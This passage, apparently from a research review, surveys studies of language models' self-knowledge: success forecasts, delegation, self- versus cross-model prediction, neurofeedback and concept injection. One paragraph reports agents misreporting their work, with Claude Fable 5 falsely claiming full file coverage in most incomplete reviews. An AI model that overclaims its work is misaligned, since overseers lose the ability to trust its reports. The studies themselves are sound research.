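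Looking for bugs lowered all three models' estimates of their own success. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so subtracting a constant would have produced about the same improvement. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, which would make their estimates better at distinguishing successes from failures if the pattern held on more tasks.

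*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) shows that some models overestimate their own success much more than others. Three models predicted how often they would succeed on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the predictions exceeded actual success by 13 points for GLM-5.2 (a large open model), 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

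The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and result, so lower is better. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored 0.30 to 0.40. The small models would have done better by always answering 50%, which would score no worse than 0.25. GLM-5.2 would have done slightly better by always answering 73%, its actual success rate.

The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made a reasonable forecast on one task from the harder set but was far off on another. On the task it misjudged, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% success rate, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the other task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and solved it once, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and solved it 29 times.

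Researchers can also estimate an agent's uncertainty without asking it. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several established measures on five models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that measurements taken early in a long task couldn't predict failure.

Newer models also make mistakes when reporting on work they have already done, which should be easier than forecasting because they have a record of it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reviewing sets of files. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in only 47 of 100 reviews, and in 39 of the other 53 it falsely claimed to have covered everything. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports the opposite error. GPT-6 Astra had to state in each message to a customer what stage the task had reached. Ignoring a formatting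 mistake, it was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time once the task was finished. Its wrong answers at that point named an earlier stage. Neither result is about forecasting, and an agent that overclaims may have the correct information and not use it.

### Choosing to solve or delegate

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between solving a maths question and handing it to a stronger system, instead of giving a percentage. The models chose before attempting each question. The 490 questions ranged from grade-school to competition problems. Every model, including those in the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, chose to solve more questions than it answered correctly, and some chose to solve nearly all of them.

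This fits the other evidence of overconfidence but doesn't prove that models are overconfident. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly could reasonably attempt them all, and it would get about a fifth wrong even if its estimate of its own ability were exactly right. Whether attempting them all is a mistake depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with asking for help.

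The study is mainly about how to train models to choose better. The researchers had each model attempt every training question five times and marked a maths question as solvable if the model succeeded at least once. They then either fine-tuned the model on examples of the right choice or used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own choices and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

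Training a model to judge its ability can change that ability, so the researchers measured it again afterwards. Models fine-tuned on the choices alone kept, on average, only about a third of their original accuracy in maths. Reinforcement learning left accuracy intact and usually produced better choices.

A model can attempt about as many questions as it can solve and still be poor at predicting which ones it will solve. After fine-tuning with explanations from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its choices about whether to attempt a question were right. Attempting every question would have been the right choice 81.8% of the time. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its choices were right.

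Yang and colleagues also checked whether the trained models had merely learned which questions are hard in general. On 722 programming problems, they compared the choices of two Qwen models with those models' own success rates and with the success rate of an unrelated model, OLMoE. After allowing for OLMoE's success, the choices still correlated with the Qwen models' own success at 0.22 to 0.32. After allowing for the Qwen models' own success, the choices correlated with OLMoE's success at 0.09 at most. The choices therefore reflect more than which problems are hard for OLMoE, although one model is a narrow measure of general difficulty.

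### Training a model to know what it knows

High accuracy can hide weak self-assessment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew each answer. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results on 90.7% of questions. But it answered 92.7% correctly, so its match rate would have been higher if it had claimed to know every answer.

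Park and colleagues used a form of d′ that compares the share of "yes" responses on questions the model got right with the share on those it got wrong. A score of zero means the "yes" responses carry no information about whether the model got a question right, and they regard 1 as moderate. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68, GPT-5.2 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.95. Small open models scored between 0.04 and 0.64.

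To improve the small models, the researchers made many copies of each with slight random changes to the weights, scored every copy, and moved the model's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies. A copy scored 2 points for a right answer that it marked as known, 0 for a wrong answer that it marked as known, and 1 for any answer that it marked as unknown. If the scoring had rewarded only accurate marking, a model could have scored perfectly by answering every question wrongly and marking every answer as unknown.

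After training, all five small models scored between 0.89 and 1.02, about the same as the much stronger commercial models. Park and colleagues report AUROC for three of the five, which reached about 0.75. Two of those three also became much better at answering "I don't know" when a new prompt allowed it, and the third improved somewhat.

These models could have learned which trivia topics sound familiar, so the researchers also tested invented facts. They trained a small model on half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Familiarity with the subject can't explain this, since nobody had written about these events before the dataset appeared. The model might still have recognised the questions it had trained on without checking whether it could recall the answers.

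Hathidara (2026) applied similar training to agents in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* The small model Qwen2.5-7B played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and at every step gave its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. It received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% receives 0.84 on average, compared with 0.80 for a forecast of 0% and 0.75 for a forecast of 50%.

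Training reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward. Much of this reduction came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have had almost no gap.

Discrimination over the first three steps also improved, from an AUROC of 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent became better at telling which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In a second game, TextWorld, it did get better at telling such attempts apart in the early steps, though Hathidara couldn't rule out that it had only become better at writing its confidence in the required format.

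### What a step counter can predict

Hathidara also compared the agents' confidence with a predictor whose confidence score falls with every step, regardless of the agent or the task. The table gives AUROCs for agents with 7 and 14 billion weights, without the training.

| Steps compared | 7B: stated confidence | 7B: step count | 14B: stated confidence | 14B: step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps, same task | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.653 | 0.683 |
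| Same step of the same task | 0.633 | 0.500 | 0.616 | 0.500 |
| First three steps, all tasks | 0.689 | 0.499 | 0.722 | 0.500 |

Across different attempts at the same task, the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than the agents did. This is because an attempt ends once the agent reaches the goal, so failing attempts tend to run longer and late steps mostly belong to failures.

An agent could use this cue without any sense of how its reasoning was going. If its confidence fell a little with every step, it would appear to notice when it was in trouble, and its AUROC would be well above 0.5. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in roughly this way, whether or not the attempt was going well.

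The same cue may have affected Barkan and colleagues' third experiment. After every tool call, the prompt showed the agent how many of its 70 calls it had used. When an agent finished early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to the later steps. Most of the OpenAI models appeared to get better at telling successes from failures as they worked. An agent that lost confidence with time would also have appeared to improve if quick tasks succeeded more often.

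The second row of the table removes the step number as a cue by comparing attempts only at the same step of the same task. A predictor that uses only the step number then does no better than chance, but the agents' confidence still predicts success to some extent, so it must reflect more than the step count. However, at the same step, one attempt may have found the right object while another has opened the same cupboard three times, and anyone reading the two transcripts could tell which was going better.

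## Does a model know more about itself than another model does?

Researchers can test whether an agent's forecast draws on information unavailable to a reader of its transcript by giving a second model the transcript and asking it to make the same prediction. If the second model is just as accurate, the agent's forecast needn't depend on such information.

The comparison is fair only if both models have the same information about the first model's past performance. If a student and a classmate both study the student's old exam results, they both learn that she is good at geometry and bad at logarithms. If she also has some sense of what she knows beyond what the results show, she should be better than her classmate at predicting which questions she will get right next time.

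### Two models, one record

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on language models in *Looking Inward*. (Kadavath and colleagues' trivia experiment with two models was a small early version.) Binder's team asked a model about its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its answer to a certain prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also gave the model the prompt itself and recorded its answer. They then fine-tuned both this model and a second one on the record. Both models had the same evidence about the first model's behaviour, but only the first could also use its own hidden states.

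The 30,000 training examples came from six sets of tasks, and the test used six others. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour 17 points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. General ability can't explain this gap, because GPT-4o was the stronger model. After the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning, the model could still predict what it would do. If it had only memorised its old behaviour, it would have kept predicting that instead.

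Binder and colleagues found this advantage on simple tasks but failed to produce it on more complex ones. Llama, for example, may have the advantage on simple tasks because it can work out its answer internally and report some feature of it, such as the third letter, whereas GPT-4o has to guess what Llama would answer. That would be privileged access without second-order computation.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two other doubts. Binder's models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection, so models may lack this ability unless they are trained to predict themselves. A model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, which could help it predict itself without introspection. The study controlled for how similar two models' internal predictions were and found no evidence of introspection.

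### Predicting which answers are right

Predicting whether a model's answer will be correct is different from predicting the answer itself, because correctness also depends on the world. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does, mainly on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Models answered in their own words, and a judge model marked their responses against the correct answers. The researchers then fine-tuned predictors on about 10,000 of one model's marked answers and tested them on about 3,500 others. They asked each predictor whether the model's answer was right, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence.

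The main pair of models was Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size. Each model learned to predict whether its own answers and the other's were correct. The predictor saw both the question and the answer in one version, and only the question in the other.

| Predictor | Whose answers | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUROC, with answer |
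|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's work, probably because Qwen knows more. It got 83.5% of MMLU right, compared with Llama's 78.3%. If Llama thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer and then approve it when asked to check it. Qwen can reject the answer because it knows that the capital is Canberra, even if it knows nothing about Llama. Qwen also judged Llama's answers better than its own, as we would expect if it tends to miss its own mistakes.

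The same thing happened within Google's Gemma 3 family. The version with 4 billion weights judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while the version with 27 billion judged those same answers with 83.1% accuracy. A test that shows the judge the answer therefore mostly measures which model knows the subject better, and a model could have some self-knowledge and still score lower than a more knowledgeable one.

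Most of this advantage disappears when the predictor isn't shown the answer, because it can no longer check the answer against its own knowledge. Without the answer, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they will be right.

These two percentages are weak evidence, though. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "yes" would be about as accurate as either model's predictions. The same is true of the predictions about Qwen. AUROC is more informative because always predicting "yes" doesn't raise it.

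By that measure, Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting both models. The calculation used earlier for skill labels, which cancels out the effect of one model being a better predictor overall, gives self-prediction a total advantage of 0.025, or a little over 0.01 per model. Two pairs of smaller models also have small positive totals when the answer is hidden, 0.018 and 0.010. Each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so chance could explain all three totals. When the answer is visible, the totals for the large pair and one of the small pairs are negative. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large advantage from self-knowledge, but it can't rule out a tiny one.

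### A shared scale of difficulty

If the predictors weren't using self-knowledge, they must have used something that works for many models. Xiao and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. When it could see the answers, it predicted each of the eight better than a copy trained only on that model's record. This was true even for predicting Qwen3-8B itself (an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.835).

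The combined records contained about eight times as many examples as a single one, which could account for some of the improvement. But the general predictor also outperformed a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record when both were tested on that Microsoft model (0.876 against 0.853), even though the general predictor's training data included no Phi-3-mini records. In another version, which was given only the question and the chosen option, hiding the name of the model that had answered lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Information about the subject and about which questions models tend to get wrong evidently mattered far more than which model had answered.

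*LLM Metacognition*, a study by the AI company Pareto led by M. Moran, reached a similar conclusion about untrained models. The researchers asked 19 models whether they could answer factual questions from SQuAD, a reading test, without the passages that contain the answers. A model's average confidence was almost unrelated to how many questions it got right. A single scale of question difficulty explained 55% of the variation in the models' yes-or-no responses, and the models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said "no".

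To test this, the researchers added a direction to the hidden states of another model, Mistral-7B, that made it more or less likely to say "yes". They could match any of the 19 models' responses about 80% of the time by changing only the strength of this direction.

The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, since two models that both say "yes" to most questions will often agree. A shared scale is also compatible with some self-knowledge, because accurate forecasts should largely agree if the same questions are hard for most models. Self-knowledge would show up as disagreements between models' forecasts that match the differences in what they know. Pareto's researchers leave open whether anything meaningful remains once the shared scale is removed. Yang and colleagues found that something meaningful did remain for programming problems, in models they had trained.

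### Whose explanation is more useful?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked them to make and explain a decision about each person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to quit. Another model, the predictor, then guessed what the first model would decide about a case that differed in at most two details. If the first model's explanation reveals how it decides, the explanation should help the predictor.

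The researchers measured how much of the predictor's error the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is about 35% of the possible improvement.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations helped the predictor more in all five families. The difference, calculated before rounding, ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 (35.0% against 33.2%) to 4.3 for GPT-5 (35.9% against 31.7%).

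In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the same employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short tenure, while Claude's cited a mix of pay, position, age and education. In a second case, with a longer-serving and better-educated employee, the two models made different predictions. All five predictors guessed correctly when given the model's own explanation and wrongly when given the other model's.

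However, explanations swapped in from other models helped about nine-tenths as much as a model's own. Since the predictors were right more than 70% of the time without any explanation, a model's own explanation adds only about 0.5 to 1 percentage point of accuracy over a swapped one.

A model's own explanation can also mislead. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women. Frontier models' explanations led every predictor to guess wrong in roughly 7% of cases.

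Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but the comparison is weaker than Binder's. The swapped explanations came from models that were explaining their own decisions and hadn't studied the first model's. The result shows that explanations are partly specific to the model that gives them, but an outsider who had seen many of GPT-5.2's decisions might still have noticed how much weight it puts on length of service.

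### Predicting oneself without training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, also found an advantage without training the models. Their Introspect-Bench has four tasks, which models must do without writing out their reasoning:

- predict a particular word, up to the tenth, in the response they would give to a prompt
- predict which side they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
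- identify which of several similarly worded questions led to a given response
- write ten clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model then tries to guess.

Models generally did better with their own behaviour or clues than other models did with them, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the researchers chose tasks on which models give different responses. This keeps a model from succeeding by giving the answer everyone gives, but it also puts an outsider with no record of the model's behaviour at a disadvantage. For example, a model can predict the fourth word of its response by starting to work out that response, but another model that does this will get its own fourth word, which is probably different.

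The clue task requires even less self-knowledge. Two copies of a model make the same word associations, so one copy's clues should suit the other even if neither knows anything about how it makes them.

The dilemmas are a better test because the prediction and the immediate answer can differ. When Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict what it would choose after reasoning, its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. So it wasn't simply repeating its immediate answers. But the mention of reasoning may just have led it to consider the dilemma more carefully.

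### Would a different prompt change the answer?

Two studies from August 2026 asked models how an edit to a prompt would affect their response, which is a harder question about themselves. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code produced a random number from 2 to 11, but the model usually gave the range as 2 to 9, apparently because the code used the names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed these "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

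They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would make a difference. As in Binder's test, they trained each model once on a record of its own behaviour and once on a record of the other's. Both predictors of a given model had the same 23,944 examples. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four predictors matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversation. A stronger model could therefore infer from the text most of what the small models had learned about themselves.

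Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) got a less consistent result in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They trained models to estimate how often an edit would change their own answers, then asked them to make the same estimate for other models. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, as in Xiao's study. But Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B showed an advantage for self-prediction on the same task.

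Strong models also make wrong predictions about their own answers. Zeng and colleagues added a misleading fact to a grade-school maths problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that this wouldn't change their answer, but GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

### Why the studies disagree

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what patterns in a model's hidden states respond to, such as names of cities, and to predict the effects of changes to its hidden states or input. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them.

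| | What the models predicted or explained | What the other model had learned from | Did the model do better on itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Features of its responses | The same record | Yes, on simple tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Hidden states and effects of changes | The same record | Generally |
| Xiao and colleagues | Whether its answers are right | The same record | No |
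| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of editing a prompt | The same record | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | How often an edit changes its answer | Training on the same task | In one pair |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for a decision | No training | Yes, slightly |
| Naphade and colleagues | Its words, choices and clues | No training | Yes |

Access to written reasoning can't explain the split, though it may add something for some models by letting them summarise reasoning that the other model never saw. The Gemma 3 models don't reason at length, and their explanations still had a small advantage. When Mayne and colleagues switched reasoning off, the advantage was 3.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.9 for GPT-5.2, though the second figure is imprecise. More reasoning didn't steadily increase the advantage. Introspect-Bench allowed no written reasoning.

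Training explains more of a model's advantage in assessing itself than privileged access does. In both studies where the other model had no training on the first model's behaviour, the first model did better on itself. We would expect this even without privileged access, because the other model had less information. When both models learned from the same record, the results were mixed.

The task probably explains much of the rest. A model can predict a feature of its next response by starting to compute that response, and Binder and colleagues found an advantage on this kind of task. Computing an answer doesn't reveal whether the answer is true. It also doesn't reveal how the model would respond to an edited prompt, unless the model can work through that prompt internally too.

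This account doesn't fit all the results. Li and colleagues found an advantage for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B when the models predicted whether removing a hint from a question would change their own answers. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage when they tested the same two models on a broader version of the task. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had found no advantage in the hint task with GPT-4o and Llama 70B. They also suggest that a more varied task may take longer to learn. A model predicting itself and a model predicting another may both first have to learn how the target generally behaves, and only then could private information give the self-predicting model an advantage.

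### What a tie can show

When another model predicts a model as well as that model predicts itself, the model may have no self-knowledge, or both may have knowledge that applies to it. Li and colleagues' results show how both could have such knowledge. They asked several models to describe patterns in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge model scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own patterns, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Comparing only the two Llamas would have suggested that Llama-3.1-8B has no special knowledge of itself, although both did better than Qwen.

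The explainers received the pattern as a list of numbers, which a different model had to learn to translate. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from the same family, scored 63.9 when it started with a random translation and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the translation to match the two models' hidden states. The smaller model's lead may therefore come partly from not needing this translation.

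Similarity is less likely to explain the tie between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, because they come from different companies, though they were trained on similar kinds of text.

Fine-tuning could also hide self-knowledge. It changes the model, so a trained model is, strictly speaking, predicting how the model behaved before training. It may also teach a model to rely on patterns in the record instead of its own uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues tested the first concern by training a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for changing its ordinary behaviour. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, but its predictions didn't improve.

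Xiao and colleagues also compared five small models without training them to predict, and again found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five. Mistral-7B had an AUROC of only 0.633 for its own answers, while Qwen3-8B had 0.844 for the same answers. But Qwen3-8B's scores were well above those of similar models trained to predict from the question alone. The untrained models therefore probably saw the answers, and if so, Qwen3-8B's better knowledge could have masked any self-knowledge in the others.

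The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines privileged access as something a model can use "under appropriate elicitation", meaning when researchers ask or train it in the right way. Under this definition, one experiment in which another model predicts a model as well as it predicts itself can't refute the hypothesis, because a better method of elicitation might always exist. But the more methods researchers try without success, the less useful such access would be to anyone relying on a model's forecasts.

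Two models can be equally accurate without using the same information. A student may expect to fail a logarithm question because it feels unfamiliar, while her classmate expects her to fail because he has seen her old results. To tell whether they use different information, we could teach her logarithms after he has studied those results. If she notices that she has improved, her forecasts should change while his stay the same. Binder and colleagues ran a similar test by changing a model's behaviour. Xiao and colleagues' target models stayed the same throughout, so old results were as useful for predicting their performance as new ones.

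## Can models report on their own internal states?

A model can often guess a skill label or its chance of success from the question alone, without examining its hidden states. Some researchers have therefore tested whether models can report on the hidden states themselves. They either turn those states into labels for the model to predict, or alter the states and ask the model whether it detects a change.

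### Labels made from hidden states

In neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience, people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. Someone who fears spiders might look at pictures of them while a scanner turns their brain activity into a fear score, and try different mental strategies to lower the score. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong et al., 2025) adapts the technique for language models.

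They used sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They ran each sentence through a model, averaged the hidden states at one layer over the whole sentence, and reduced the result to a single score. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the averaged numbers, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that the researchers set, then:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

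The label is 1 if the score is above the median and 0 if it is below. Each set of weights defines a direction in the hidden states. One direction separated moral sentences from immoral ones as well as possible. The others were principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most across sentences. Most of these had no obvious meaning.

The model then read a series of sentences with their labels and predicted the label of a new one. The prompt described the label as a score of the "activation of your brain" but didn't explain how to calculate it. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and did better on components that accounted for more of the variation. A classifier with full access to the hidden states did much better. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their own activity, which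 they call a "metacognitive space".

The weakness of this design is that the hidden states are computed from the sentence. If kind acts mostly have the label 1 and cruel acts the label 0, the model can label the next sentence as a person would, by judging whether the act is kind, without observing its hidden states.

### A classifier that sees only the words

To test what the model's success depended on, Singh and colleagues first shuffled the labels "moral" and "immoral" at random among the sentences and found the direction that best fitted the shuffled labels. Labels based on this direction still described the model's hidden states but had nothing to do with morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

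This drop isn't decisive on its own, because Li and colleagues already hold that models can monitor only some directions, and an arbitrary one may not be among them. There were also fewer examples than numbers in a hidden state, so many different directions would have fitted them. Singh and colleagues addressed the second problem by repeating the test on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that can read much longer prompts, and got the same result.

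Their other control weakens the case for privileged access more. They trained a simple classifier on the model's initial numerical representations of the words, before any processing, averaged over each sentence. For the first principal component, the classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did from the same number of examples. The information was therefore in the words, and the model didn't need privileged access to find it. The model's accuracy isn't evidence that it used its hidden states in some special way, though it may have.

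In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) chose a target that sounds more like self-knowledge, the conflict between what a model has learned and the information in its prompt. One prompt contains the false statement that George Auriol worked in London, rather than Paris, followed by a question about where he worked. The researchers measured how often they could decode each city from the model's hidden states and sorted the results into three levels. The model then had to predict the level from labelled examples.

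Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the unprocessed numbers for two names, the subject and the false answer (here, George Auriol and London).

| Correct level (%) | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Classifier with two names | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |

The classifier never saw the rest of the prompt, so it had no sign of a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on something as simple as how common the names are. But the comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from 450 examples and the model from only 30. The result shows that the names contain enough information for a classifier to match the model, but it doesn't show that the model relied on them.

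### Scores that a reader can't decode

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) removed the clues in the text by having a model repeat one sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model saw a score from 0 to 100, which it had to maximise without knowing what the score measured. In some sessions the score rose as the model's hidden states became more positive in tone, in others it rose as they became more negative, and in the rest it was random. Someone reading the conversation couldn't work out which feature the score rewarded. A model that could sense and adjust its own states should have pushed them in opposite directions in the first two kinds of session.

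This is harder than predicting a label, since the model has to change its hidden states and not just report them. Aoki and colleagues made 120 comparisons across four models, using sentences about feelings, morals and facts. In 45 of them, the difference was in the right direction and larger than chance would explain. But every effect was small, at less than half a standard deviation, and the pattern was erratic. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 19 of its 30 comparisons, while the larger Qwen3-32B succeeded in only 6.

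Forty-five successes are too many to dismiss as luck, but they may not require any self-monitoring. The hidden states drifted towards the positive in all three kinds of session, so sessions that rewarded positivity would have come to show higher scores than those that penalised it. High scores resemble praise, and a conversation full of them might make a model's hidden states more positive without the model monitoring them. More than half of the successes came from the sentences about feelings, which would fit this explanation.

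*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison between models. When models could write their own sentences, some moved their scores considerably, but another model of similar ability moved those scores just as far when it saw the same scores and wrote the sentences for them. The models had learned which sentences scored well, which an outsider could also learn. When the researchers fixed the sentence, three of ten models still moved their scores in the right direction, by at most 2 points on a 100-point scale. This is better evidence that a few models can influence their hidden states without changing the text, because most of the scores measured directions in those states that have no obvious meaning and that praise is less likely to affect. However, the influence is tiny, and nobody has traced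 how it works.

### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's hidden states directly, much as Kumaran and colleagues did to raise and lower Gemma's confidence. To find a pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's hidden states just before it responded to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. The result was a list of numbers that roughly represents dust. In a method called concept injection, a program can add this list to the model's hidden states at any layer while the model is answering a different question.

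Lindsey told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. After Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported noticing an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting.

A trial counted as a success if the model said that it detected something and then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models then publicly available claimed to detect one.

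The order matters because a model that had already written about dust could infer the injection from its own words, much as Gemini inferred its temperature. The yes-or-no question matters for a similar reason. A model pushed strongly towards the word "dust" will say "dust" when asked what it is thinking about, even if it hasn't noticed the push. But that push doesn't also favour the word "yes", so a "yes" requires some further step between the injected pattern and the answer. Lindsey takes this as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, but accepts that it isn't a demonstration.

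Lindsey ruled out two less interesting explanations for the model's "yes" answers. Injections might make a model agree with anything, so Lindsey injected the same concepts during unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model didn't say "yes" any more often. An injection might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, and claiming a detection would give it an opportunity to do so. When Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it had detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

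The model usually failed to report the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept had still affected its wording. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers seemed to reflect the injected concept.

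Another experiment tested whether a model consults its earlier states without being told to introspect. Lindsey made Claude Opus 4.1 appear to have answered a question with the irrelevant word "bread". When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also added the pattern for bread to the model's hidden states before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have compared the word with its earlier state, which is a useful kind of monitoring, but here it also led the model to take credit for a word that Lindsey had written.

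### "Apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. The table gives each model's rates at its best layer, counting only coherent replies. The best layer for naming wasn't always the best for detection.

| | Said it detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
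|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models detected far more injections than they could identify. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. It also gives "apple" a 97% probability when simply asked to name a word. "Apple" was Llama's most common wrong guess too, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words related to the injected concept. If the models had a vague sense of the concept, they should have made related mistakes, such as "sand" for "dust" or "river" for "ocean".

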